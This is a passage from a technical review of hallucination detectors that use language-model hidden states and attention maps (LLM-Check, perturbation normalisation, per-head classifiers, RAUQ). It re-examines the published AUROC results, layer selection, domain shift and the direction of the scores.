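| Hidden Score minus window entropy | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Hidden Score minus INSIDE | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The Attention Score's lead is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The results do not show that the Hidden Score is better than perplexity or entropy. The difference of about 4 points between the Attention Scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B could also be due to sampling error.

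For the output-probability scores perplexity, entropy and window entropy, the reported AUROC values for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimals. The accuracies and the true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate are also identical, but the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differ. Such exact agreement is surprising because these are different models with different tokenisers. *D-Score* reports the same AUROC values for these baselines and for the Hidden Score, so it is not an independent check. Until someone recomputes the values, comparisons with the output-probability scores are uncertain for both models.

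### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Sriramanan and colleagues used the evaluation passages to choose the best layer for both the Attention Score and the Hidden Score, which makes both results somewhat optimistic. If all 32 layers performed at chance and their errors were independent, the best one would still be expected to reach about 56.5 with 167 examples per class. Real layers have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller. Selection alone could not plausibly produce the Attention Score's 72.34, but it could account for part of the Hidden Score's modest margin over chance.

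The choice of layer matters more for the Attention Score, which fluctuates much more between layers than the Hidden Score does. Sriramanan and colleagues compute each layer's performance from only 5, 20 or 50 pairs of passages and compare the pattern across layers with that of the full dataset. They find a fair degree of agreement and conclude that a few labelled pairs can help choose a layer. Layers 19 to 23 come close to the best Attention Score result for a 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B.

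Small samples give very imprecise AUROC values, as the estimates below show for a true AUROC of 72.

| Pairs used to compare layers | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 167 | 3 |

Comparing layers is somewhat easier than these figures imply, because a passage that is hard to classify from one layer is often hard to classify from neighbouring layers too. But five pairs give only 25 comparisons between a hallucinated and a correct passage, so the AUROC moves by 4 points if the result of one comparison changes.

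The small samples also came from the same dataset as the full results, so some agreement between them is expected. A stricter test would be to choose a layer using a few pairs and measure its AUROC on the remaining passages, but Sriramanan and colleagues do not report this. However, the best layers for the three models (19, 21 and 23) are all in the recommended range, which suggests that fixing a layer there in advance would keep much of the Attention Score's advantage on this benchmark.

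That range does not hold for all their data. For unverifiable statements in FAVA-Annotation, the best Attention Score came from layer 5, and on the SelfCheckGPT sentences even early layers were among the best. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found a similar problem with classifiers trained on the hidden state of a text's last token. The best layer was always intermediate, but its position varied substantially between datasets and models. *D-Score* also reports results from the best layer, but recommends that a deployed detector use a layer chosen on separate data.

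### Detection with few false alarms

At a 5% false positive rate, the Attention Score's large lead almost disappears. The printed rates for Llama-2-7B correspond to these numbers of hallucinated passages:

| Method | Detected, out of 167 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Score (layer 21) | 25 | 14.97% |
| INSIDE | 22 | 13.17% |
| Hidden Score (layer 20) | 20 | 11.98% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 3.59% |

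The Attention Score's AUROC is 13 points higher than INSIDE's, but at a 5% false positive rate it detects only three more hallucinated passages. Most of its advantage therefore comes from thresholds that flag many more correct passages. The 5% rate allows about eight false alarms among 167 correct passages, so a few unusual passages can move the threshold and change the detection rate considerably.

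The choice of layer matters here too. Layer 19 of Llama-2-7B detects 39 passages, or 23.35%, although its AUROC is slightly lower than layer 21's. The rate is 24.55% with Vicuna-7B and 15.57% with Llama-3-8B. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that detection at low false positive rates has significant room for improvement.

### Results by type of error

They also tested five types of annotated error separately on balanced sets. The scores in this table are again AUROC at the best layer.

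| Type of error | Samples | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, such as a wrong name | 374 | 67.93 | 64.64 | 60.14 | 45.91 |
| Relation between entities | 50 | 58.72 | 64.32 | 58.08 | 55.84 |
| Invented content | 120 | 80.53 | 75.22 | 69.03 | 44.08 |
| Subjective statement | 182 | 56.32 | 67.14 | 48.36 | 61.15 |
| Unverifiable statement | 174 | 63.32 | 67.83 | 49.25 | 60.22 |

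The Hidden Score does best on invented content, where it leads the Attention Score by 5.3 points. With 60 samples per class, the standard error of that gap is about 6 points if the two estimates are independent, so the order could easily change in another sample. At a 5% false positive rate, the Attention Score leads instead, detecting 31.67% of the invented content against the Hidden Score's 16.67%. The order also reverses at this rate for entity errors, of which the Attention Score detects 21.39% and the Hidden Score 14.44%.

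Perplexity and entropy have nearly opposite strengths. Perplexity works best on invented content and is slightly below chance on subjective and unverifiable statements. Entropy scores above 60 on those statements but falls below chance on invented content. Sriramanan and colleagues note that reversing an output-probability score helps with some error types, and suggest flagging a range of values instead of everything above a threshold. Anyone using such a detector would need to choose the range before seeing the labels, and a real passage may contain several types of error at once.

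The breakdown does not fully match the main test. A balanced set of 374 entity samples has 187 hallucinated ones, more than the 167 in the main test. Weighted by sample size, the Hidden Score's five results average 65.9, well above its overall 58.44, while the Attention Score's average 67.2, below its overall 72.34. Different layers, passages with several errors and the missing results for contradictory statements could all contribute to these differences. The breakdown is weak evidence about how the overall results arise because the paper does not describe how the sets were built, including whether the comparison texts could contain other errors.

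### Summaries with a source document

*RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote with source documents in the prompt, along with human annotations of unsupported words. Sriramanan and colleagues used its news summaries. They computed all the scores with Llama-2-7B, both for its own summaries and for those of four other models.

The paper does not state how many summaries each test contains, but the likely numbers can be inferred from the detection rates. For GPT-4, the nonzero rates are 3.70% and 7.41%, which match one and two out of 27. The other group sizes in the table were inferred the same way, and weighting by them reproduces the printed averages.

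| Model that wrote the summaries | Summaries per class | Attention Score | Hidden Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 221 | 54.19 | 54.11 | 53.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 145 | 60.05 | 59.67 | 52.46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 101 | 60.01 | 59.31 | 56.97 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 63.51 | 61.87 | 52.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 193 | 55.37 | 53.68 | 52.11 |
| Weighted average without Llama-2-7B | 466 | 58.30 | 57.24 | 53.27 |

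On the model's own summaries, both scores are about 1.5 standard errors above chance, even before correcting for the choice of the best layer, which is too little to show that either works. The averages over the other models' summaries are about four standard errors above chance, so they probably reflect a real but small effect. Using the internal states of the model that wrote the text had no visible benefit.

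Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that their method works better on text from larger models. They cite the Hidden Score's results, which are 54.11 for Llama-2-7B, 59.67 for Llama-2-13B, 59.31 for the largest Llama-2 model and 61.87 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is too imprecise to support a trend, because it rests on 27 summaries per class and has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The Attention Score is higher on the GPT-4 text, but its 95% interval still runs from about 49 to 78. The gain from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B is 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.3.

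### Inserted errors

A language model created the pairs in the FAVA training data by inserting specific errors into correct passages, so the two versions have nearly the same wording. The "Big Al" responses are one such pair. Sriramanan and colleagues tested the first 250 pairs and included the reference documents in the prompt.

| Score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Window entropy | 77.00 | 78.44 |
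| Entropy | 74.36 | 79.24 |
| Perplexity | 74.20 | 73.48 |
| Attention Score | 69.57 | 71.91 |
| Hidden Score | 51.44 | Not reported |

Even at its best layer, the Hidden Score is indistinguishable from chance. The Attention Score works, but with Llama-2-7B, window entropy beats it by 7.4 points and detects 34% of the edited passages at a 5% false positive rate, while the Attention Score detects 11.6%. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the strong entropy results to the editing, which may disturb the probabilities of the whole sequence. An inserted phrase may be unlikely given the surrounding text, whereas a model's own errors are phrases to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

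This dataset is useful for testing the Attention Score because the passages in each pair match closely, so differences in subject and length matter less than in FAVA-Annotation. AUROC makes little use of this pairing because it also compares hallucinated passages with correct ones on unrelated subjects. The share of pairs in which the edited version scores higher would be a more direct measure, but the published results don't include it.

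### Sentences from biographies

For the SelfCheckGPT sentences, Sriramanan and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags. A random score would reach about 73 on this measure, rather than the 50 it would reach on AUROC, because 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences are hallucinated.

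| Method | Area, Llama-2 | Area, Llama-3 | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 80.04 | 79.96 | 9.41% and 9.48% |
| Attention Score with sampled responses in the prompt | 79.46 | 78.49 | 8.76% and 7.11% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 72.84 | 75.06 | 4.81% and 5.10% |

The Attention Score's 80 is therefore only about 7 points above chance. SelfCheckGPT with Llama-2 is at chance, so beating it is weak evidence of the Attention Score's quality. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that SelfCheckGPT's stronger original results may have benefited from using GPT-3-type models both to write the biographies and to judge them. Adding the sampled responses to the prompt did not raise the area under the curve but increased the running time.

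The best accuracy in this test was 61.21%. If accuracy means the share of sentences classified correctly, labeling every sentence hallucinated would score higher, at 73%. The sentences also come from shared biographies and include earlier sentences as context, so they provide less evidence than 1,908 independent examples would.

### The claimed speedups

Sriramanan and colleagues claim speedups of up to 45 and 450 times over other methods. Both figures appear to refer to the Attention Score, because INSIDE took 444 times as long as the Attention Score in the measured times, and the FAVA model, at 9.71 seconds per example, took 44 times as long. The Hidden Score is about 36 times faster than INSIDE and 3.6 times faster than the FAVA model.

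The larger speedup would shrink if INSIDE sampled fewer responses. Entropy, which also needs only one forward pass, took 0.23 seconds, so speed is no reason to prefer the Attention Score to the output-probability scores. The choice depends on detection performance, where the Attention Score led on FAVA-Annotation and entropy led on the inserted errors.

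## Which kinds of error raise the scores and which lower them

The passages in FAVA-Annotation differ in subject, wording and length as well as in truth, so we can't tell from a high AUROC there what raised the scores. In a more controlled experiment in 2025, Yeats and colleagues wrote short answers from a fixed template, changed one property at a time, and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each answer with teacher forcing.

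Their 550 questions consist of 400 multiplications of whole numbers from 40 to 59, 70 questions about the year of a famous event, and 80 questions about how often a word appears in a sequence that repeats it 3 to 12 times. The response always quotes the question before answering it, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Each type of error has three levels of severity, and the table gives the most severe.

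| Type of error | Change to the correct text |
|---|---|
| Factual error | The number is off by 100 to 999 (multiplication), 21 to 50 (dates) or 3 (counting) |
| Under-confidence | The word "not" comes before the correct number |
| Irrelevance | The prompt asks a question from another domain |
| Incoherence | The response appears four times, with a wrong number in the first three |
| Incompleteness | The response stops after 70% of its length |

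Not all of these texts are false. An irrelevant response is a true statement that answers a different question, and a truncated one probably ends before it reaches the number. The milder levels of under-confidence use "probably" and "maybe", but the most severe level, "is not 2438", denies the correct answer. The published AUROC values for under-confidence cover only that level, so they measure how the scores respond to negation rather than to hedging.

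### False numbers

The next table shows each score's AUROC at its best layer for the most severe factual errors. It includes matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the token vectors' total squared length is spread across directions.

| Domain | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Dates | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
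| All three pooled | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

False numbers tend to raise both LLM-Check scores, and larger errors are usually easier to detect. On multiplication, the Attention Score's AUROC is 0.71 for errors of 1 to 9 and 0.86 for errors of 100 to 999.

If each correct answer had one false version, the standard error at chance would be about 0.05 for both dates and counting, so the Hidden Score's 0.53 on counting is indistinguishable from chance. The Attention Score's 0.65 is about three standard errors above chance, before any correction for choosing the best of 32 layers.

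Counting questions are difficult for the Hidden Score because their prompts consist largely of one repeated word. The vectors of the repeated words are probably close to linearly dependent, so a prompt with twelve repetitions could score very differently from one with three, whatever the answer. Yeats and colleagues found that the Hidden Score varied much more on counting than on multiplication, but they attribute this to the scale of the hidden states.

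The best layer also depends on the domain. For the most severe errors, both scores work best at layers 30 and 31 (numbered from 0) on multiplication, and at layers 14 to 16 on dates and counting. These layers all fall outside the range of 19 to 23 that Sriramanan and colleagues found best for the Attention Score.

All the false numbers were inserted into the text rather than generated by the model. Yeats and colleagues consider them a reasonable substitute for the model's own mistakes because the model is not aware that it did not write the text. However, the model itself may rarely produce a product that is off by several hundred. Results on inserted errors also failed to carry over with FAVA, where entropy beat the Attention Score on the inserted errors in the training data but not on FAVA-Annotation. The multiplication results may therefore overstate how well the scores detect a model's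 own arithmetic errors.

### Irrelevant, repeated and truncated answers

For the other types of error, the pooled AUROC values range from almost 0 to 1.

| Type of error, all domains pooled | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number with "not" | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Irrelevance | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Incompleteness | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Incoherence | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

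Both scores rise far more reliably for a true answer to a different question than for a false answer to the question asked. This could be because the correct response quotes a question that already appears in the prompt, so the quoted tokens can attend to their earlier copies and may have similar vectors. In the irrelevant version, the quoted question has no earlier copy. On the pooled data, the Hidden Score works best at layer 0 and the Attention Score at layer 5. Layers this early can combine only limited information across the text, which also suggests that the scores reflect overlapping words rather than relevance. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

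Incoherence reverses the order. An incoherent response contains three false statements, yet it has a higher Hidden Score than the single true statement in only 3% of pairs. The table gives the highest AUROC among all layers, so the reversal occurs at every layer. Yeats and colleagues point out that a detector that flags high scores would miss such responses.

The way they built the incoherent texts suggests a reason, although this is an untested inference. Repeating the response three more times adds tokens that closely resemble earlier ones, so their vectors lie near the span of the earlier vectors and lower the Hidden Score. If each repeated token contributed a tenth of the squared distance of its first occurrence, the average log squared distance over the four copies would fall by three quarters of ln 10, or 1.73.

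The extra tokens would also lower the Attention Score, because each token has more earlier tokens to attend to. If the prompt and each response have 20 tokens and attention is uniform, the correct text would score −2.76 and the text with four responses −3.64. Heads that attend to matching words could lower the score further, because every repeated token has at least one earlier copy.

Truncation, by contrast, shortens the response. Cutting the 20-token response to 14 tokens would raise the uniform-attention score from −2.76 to −2.61, and both LLM-Check scores do rise on incomplete responses. Truncation also removes the number at the end, so length is not the only difference.

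Matrix entropy moves the other way, rising on incoherent responses and tending to fall on incomplete ones, with an AUROC of 0.00 for incomplete multiplication answers. An artificial example shows how repetition can raise matrix entropy while lowering the Hidden Score. Suppose one token vector has a squared length of 90, ten others have a squared length of 1, and all eleven are perpendicular. The long vector holds 90% of the total squared length, and the matrix entropy is 0.56. Adding three exact copies of each short vector reduces the long vector's share to 69% and raises the entropy to 1.33. The Hidden Score falls to minus infinity because the copies add no new directions.

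A useful control would repeat the correct response four times without changing the number. If this lowered the two LLM-Check scores as much as the incoherent version did, the cause would be repetition rather than contradiction. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones would catch the incoherent responses in this experiment, but it might also flag correct but repetitive text, such as lists or song lyrics.

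### Why pooling the domains hides the errors

The Hidden Score reaches 0.92 on multiplication and 0.69 on dates, but only 0.57 on the pooled data. Yeats and colleagues attribute this drop to domain shift. The typical score differs so much between domains that a correct answer in one can score higher than a false answer in another.

The size of the drop follows from how AUROC counts pairs. The pooled data contain 75 multiplication, 70 date and 80 counting questions. If each has one false version, only a third of the pairs compare a false and a correct answer from the same domain:

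(75² + 70² + 80²) / 225² = 0.334

Suppose the domains are so far apart that the domain alone decides every other comparison. If counting texts always scored higher than date texts, false counting answers would beat all correct date answers, but false date answers would lose to all correct counting answers. The two groups contain the same number of pairs, so they average 0.5. The pooled AUROC would then be

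0.334 × (average AUROC within domains) + 0.666 × 0.5

For the most severe errors, the average within domains, weighted by the number of pairs, is 0.71 for the Hidden Score and 0.75 for the Attention Score. The formula gives pooled values of 0.57 and 0.58, against measured values of 0.57 and 0.60. This suggests that comparisons between domains contribute almost nothing for the Hidden Score and a little for the Attention Score. The evidence is only approximate, because the domain results come from different layers while each pooled result uses a single layer. Yeats and colleagues also found that domain shift affects the Attention Score least, and suggest that the softmax normalisation is the reason.

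Sriramanan and colleagues took the similar mean Attention Scores of three sources within FAVA-Annotation as a sign of consistency across domains. The means don't establish this without the spread of the scores. The largest difference between them, 0.18, should be compared with the gap between hallucinated and correct texts rather than with a score of −5. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.72 would correspond to a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. That gap would be 0.17 if the standard deviation were 0.2, about the same as the difference between sources, but 0.84 if it were 1, in which case the difference between sources would matter little.

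The two findings may be compatible. FAVA-Annotation mixes its sources, and the Attention Score reached 0.72 on the mixture, so domain shift did not prevent detection there. But FAVA-Annotation's passages are probably more alike than a multiplication and a list of repeated words. The experiment by Yeats and colleagues shows that the scores can't be assumed to be consistent for a general chatbot, which has to apply one threshold to very different kinds of text.

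### Perturbation normalisation

To reduce domain shift, Yeats and colleagues compare each text with altered versions of itself. Their method, called perturbation normalisation, has four steps:

1. Find the tokens that contain the answer.
2. Make six versions of the response by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the answer.
3. Run the model over every version and compute the score f for each.
4. Subtract the mean μ of the six altered scores from the original score, and divide by their standard deviation s.

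Normalised score = (f − μ) / s

If the original answer is correct, all six altered answers are false and should score higher, so the normalised score should be clearly negative. Suppose the correct answer, 2438, scores −3.00 and the altered versions score −2.94, −2.92, −2.90, −2.90, −2.88 and −2.86. Their mean is −2.90 and standard deviation 0.026, so the normalised score is −3.9. Adding the same amount to all seven scores would not change this result, so normalisation removes any constant difference between domains.

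A false answer should not stand out from its neighbours in this way. If the original answer were 2440, subtracting 2 would produce the correct answer, 2438. If 2438 scored −3.00 and all the false answers scored −2.90, the normalised score of 2440 would be +0.45.

On the pooled data with the mildest factual errors, normalisation raised the Hidden Score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the Attention Score's from 0.55 to 0.89. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96. The improvement shows that the Hidden Score does respond to counting errors, an effect that variation between questions had hidden. If it still ranked counting answers at random, the pooled AUROC could not exceed 0.94, even with every other comparison correct.

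The test suits the method unusually well, because the errors and the alterations are both small changes to a number. The smallest counting errors are off by 1, so one of the six altered versions always contains the correct answer. The same is true of date errors of 1, 2 or 5 years. Normalised scores also separated the larger errors from correct answers in the later layers, so the method does not depend entirely on this overlap between errors and alterations.

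The main drawback is that the detector no longer works in a single pass. It must score seven versions of each answer, although the causal mask lets a program reuse the states of all tokens before the answer. Seven full runs at the speed Sriramanan and colleagues measured for the Attention Score would take about 1.5 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for INSIDE. That estimate covers only one answer, and a passage with 20 separate claims would need 120 altered versions.

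The answer must also be easy to find and alter. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could locate it in real text. Choosing alternatives is harder for a name or an explanation than for a number, and unusual names could change the score just because of how they are worded or tokenised. The same seven runs would also give the probability the model assigns to each version of the answer, which is an obvious baseline, but the published results compare the three normalised measures only with their original forms.

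### Whether high scores indicate hallucination

Sriramanan and colleagues associate high scores with hallucination, and the false numbers in the template experiment support this. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* instead treats high hidden-state and attention scores as signs of reliability, but its measurements do not support that view. Its attention measure performed at chance. So did the measure its results table calls spectral entropy, which is apparently the hidden-state score and had an AUROC of 0.501 with a spread of 0.048. The table also links sparse spectral patterns with factual text, which fits poorly with treating high hidden-state scores as reliable.

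In that study, false details may also have raised the scores while repeated reconsideration lowered them, as in the incoherent template responses. The texts are long reasoning chains from a dataset built with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. The researchers tested the detectors with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For questions about correct facts, chains that ended in hallucinations contained an average of 9.3 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 in the control group. Total length hardly differed, at about 1,620 and 1,650 tokens including the answers. These opposing effects are a conjecture, and scores unrelated to hallucination would produce the same result.

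*D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide stronger evidence for the opposite direction. It reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the token vectors of wrong answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems were less spread out than those of correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.74. However, it measures spread as the average distance of the vectors from their mean, which can rank texts differently from the Hidden Score. In the earlier example with two texts of three unit vectors each, text A has cosines of 0.8 between all pairs, while text B has two nearly parallel vectors and a third perpendicular to both. The average distance is 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B, but the Hidden Scores are −0.75 and −1.31. Wrong answers can therefore be less spread out by this measure and still have higher Hidden Scores.

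Factors other than error may also raise the Hidden Score. *CLAWS* describes it as measuring the diversity of representations and tests it on typical, creative and hallucinated mathematical solutions. An unusual but correct solution could plausibly have diverse token vectors too.

The conflict is harder to dismiss for self-attention. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) measured it on four models' own answers to questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels matched manual checks in 87% to 92% of sampled cases. In most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, hallucinated answers had higher average self-attention, especially in the later layers. In most heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, they had lower average self-attention, though the difference was less statistically significant.

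The template experiment, where false numbers raised the Attention Score, also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two studies differ in whether the model wrote the errors and in how they average self-attention. Jalilifard and colleagues average the weights themselves, so a few large weights can dominate the result. The Attention Score averages the logarithms of the weights, which gives very small weights much more influence. The plain average also depends on length. With uniform attention, it would be 0.107 for a 40-token text and 0.052 for a 100-token text. If hallucinated answers were longer, that alone could produce the reversed pattern in Llama.

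Computing the Attention Score on Llama's own answers, with hallucinated and correct answers matched for length, would show whether the disagreement is real. It is still unclear whether hallucinations raise or lower the scores, and the direction may depend on the model and the type of error. Anyone using either score on a new kind of text therefore needs some labelled examples to establish the direction as well as the threshold.

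## Later tests of the scores, averaged and head by head

In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues tested the Attention Score on answers generated by the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from six datasets of 817 to 10,000 questions each. Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged wrong counted as hallucinations.

A later test compared the original Attention Score, which adds up the log-determinants over the heads, with AttnLogDet, which gives them separately to a trained classifier, here logistic regression. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the classifier can use 1,024 numbers per answer instead of one.

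The table gives the average AUROC over the six datasets. The last two columns belong to classifiers that use several numbers from each head.

| Model | Attention Score | Per-head log-determinants | Largest self-attention weights | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

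Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the Attention Score ranges from 0.49 to 0.59 and the per-head version from 0.69 to 0.85. The original score is close to chance here, far below the 0.72 that Sriramanan and colleagues reported on FAVA-Annotation. They scored longer passages and used the labels to pick the best layer, while the main comparison here appears to combine all layers.

### What the separate heads add

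Binkowski and colleagues also tested each head of Llama-3.1-8B on its own, using its answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They applied a Mann–Whitney test, which amounts to asking whether a head's AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 80% of heads for the log-determinants and in 91% for the Laplacian eigenvalues. (The figure's caption prints the 80% under the name of another feature, but the plot shows the log-determinants.)

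These shares are a poor measure of the signal's strength. TriviaQA has 7,983 questions, and an AUROC of 0.513 would be significant with 4,000 hallucinated and 4,000 correct answers. Most heads therefore carry some information about the label, but many may carry very little.

Averaging can cancel out a signal if heads respond in opposite directions. Suppose hallucination raises one head's log-determinant by half a standard deviation and lowers another's by the same amount, and the two heads otherwise vary independently. Each head alone has an AUROC of 0.64 once its direction is known. Their average has an AUROC of 0.50, while their difference reaches 0.69. A classifier can learn from labelled examples to subtract one head from the other instead of averaging them.

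Cancellation probably doesn't fully explain the jump from 0.54 to 0.78. The classifier can also ignore heads that contribute only noise, and it can use one head to correct another for the length of the text. It might even use length directly. Under uniform attention, a head's log-determinant depends only on length, so if wrong answers tended to be longer, the classifier could exploit that without detecting anything about truth. A classifier given only token counts and another restricted to positive head weights would help separate these explanations. If the positive-weight classifier did much worse than the unrestricted one, heads whose scores move in opposite directions would account for much of the gain.

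### Adding the attention that each token receives

The Laplacian eigenvalues in the last column of the table are the diagonal entries of the Laplacian matrix. Each entry is the average attention that a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus its self-attention weight. For the three-token attention matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the entries are −0.30, −0.05 and 0. Changing the last row to (0, 0.8, 0.2) redirects attention from the first token to the second. This leaves the determinant, and therefore the Attention Score, unchanged, but the Laplacian entries become −0.47, 0.20 and 0.

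Classifiers trained on the largest Laplacian eigenvalues of each head beat those trained on log-determinants in 17 of the 18 combinations, by 0.03 on average. But they received up to 100 numbers per head instead of one, and Binkowski and colleagues reported results for whichever number of eigenvalues worked best. A fairer comparison is with classifiers that received up to 100 of the largest self-attention weights of each head. The Laplacian classifiers still scored about 0.03 higher, and on TriviaQA five Laplacian eigenvalues per head worked better than 100 self-attention weights. Using many self-attention weights per head was hardly better than using one log-determinant, which suggests that the diagonal of the attention map contains little more information that these classifiers can use.

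SinkProbe's sink scores are the same averages as the Laplacian's, but without the self-attention weight subtracted. In 2026, Binkowski and colleagues found that SinkProbe outperformed the Laplacian in most tests across seven datasets and four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. This also suggests that the subtraction is unnecessary, although a token's self-attention weight still enters its sink score as one term of the average.

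The same comparison includes the untrained Attention Score, aggregated over all layers and heads. Its AUROC values can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the later experiments add two sets of mathematical word problems and may compute the score differently. The later formula averages over tokens and heads, while the 2025 description mentions only a sum over heads. If the earlier code did not divide by the number of tokens, its score would depend much more on length, and the two versions could rank the same answers differently. Sriramanan and colleagues recommend using a single layer chosen in advance, which neither version tests.

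### Attention to the previous token

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* introduces RAUQ, a single-pass detector that selects heads without labels. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head that puts the most attention on the immediately preceding token, averaged over the response. It then gives each token a confidence value

c_i = α P_i + (1 − α) a_i,i−1 c_i−1

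Here P_i is the probability the model gave the token, a_i,i−1 is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α is a constant, 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. The first token's confidence is its probability. RAUQ averages −ln c_i over the response for each layer and takes the highest average among the middle third of the layers.

Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.8. With a weight of 0.5 on the preceding token, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If the weight falls to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.24, even though the probability is unchanged. Low confidence in one token also lowers the confidence of the next. This matters because a model can assign a high probability to a continuation that follows from an earlier mistake.

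The paper describes the weights on the previous token as the eigenvalues that LLM-Check uses. Those eigenvalues are the self-attention weights a_ii, one place to the right of a_i,i−1 in the matrix. The mix-up may come from row labeling. While a model is generating token i, its newest input is token i − 1, so the last weight in the newest row is token i − 1's attention to itself. Someone who labels that row by the token being generated would call this attention to the previous token, and RAUQ would then be using the diagonal. However, the paper defines the weight as going from token i to token i − 1, and Volodichev and colleagues implement it that way, as a separate quantity from the diagonal.

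The experiments measure detection with the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much average answer quality improves when a system withholds its least certain answers, up to half of them. Withholding answers in random order scores 0, and withholding them in the best possible order scores 1. The table gives the mean ratio over 12 datasets for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning.

| Method | Prediction rejection ratio |
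|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, response tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, response tokens and selected heads | 0.144 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

Leaving out the prompt and selecting heads each improve the Attention Score slightly, but the improved score still performs far worse than perplexity. Selecting heads without labels therefore achieves only a small part of the gain that the per-head results suggested might be possible, although the two experiments use different measures and datasets.

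Most of RAUQ's advantage over the Attention Score appears only when RAUQ uses the output probabilities, so the gap does not show that attention to the previous token is more informative than the diagonal of the attention map. No row of the table changes only which attention entries are used. Removing attention from RAUQ's formula lowers the mean from 0.413 to 0.330, so attention does contribute. But replacing the attention weights with gradient-based importance values lowered the mean on seven datasets only from 0.444 to 0.440, so the signal need not come from attention itself. RAUQ's lead over perplexity is also uncertain, because the same RAUQ setting scores 0.452 on CNN/DailyMail news summaries in the main results but 0.157 in another table of the paper, where its mean over the 12 datasets is 0.388.

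### A direction that changes with the dataset

The RAUQ paper describes the Attention Score as a measure of confidence, which implies that high self-attention indicates a good answer. LM-Polygraph's implementation uses the same direction, while LLM-Check uses the opposite one. In the RAUQ experiments, the Attention Score has a mean AUROC of 0.54 over four models and three tasks, compared with 0.71 for perplexity. If the code follows the paper's description, reversing the score to match LLM-Check would give a mean AUROC of 0.46.

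Larger effects of opposite sign offset each other in the average. The next table gives the Attention Score's prediction rejection ratio on five of the datasets. A negative value means that withholding the answers with the lowest self-attention is worse than withholding answers at random.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Falcon-3-10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | −0.142 | −0.105 | −0.112 | −0.073 |
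| MedQUAD, medical questions | −0.295 | 0.022 | −0.150 | −0.037 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic problems | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.268 | 0.210 |
| CNN/DailyMail, news summaries | 0.258 | 0.250 | 0.291 | 0.227 |

Except on MedQUAD, the sign is the same for all four models on each of these datasets, so the direction seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. This would make sense if the score mainly tracked a property of the texts, such as length. On MMLU, the models wrote at most three tokens after a prompt with five worked examples, so nearly all the terms in the average came from the prompt. A positive result there may mean only that longer questions are harder. Long arithmetic problems are plausibly harder too, and their solutions take more tokens. Comparing the score with the token count alone would test this explanation.

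Instruction tuning may also change the results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a version of the same base model that Meta trained further on instructions and human preferences. The table compares the two models on the same tasks. The base model's average leaves out TruthfulQA because the tuned model's results apparently don't include it.

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.00 | 0.09 |
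| Summarisation | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Translation | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Each model wrote its own answers, so these differences could come from the texts or from how the models process them. Running both models on the same labelled texts would separate the two effects.

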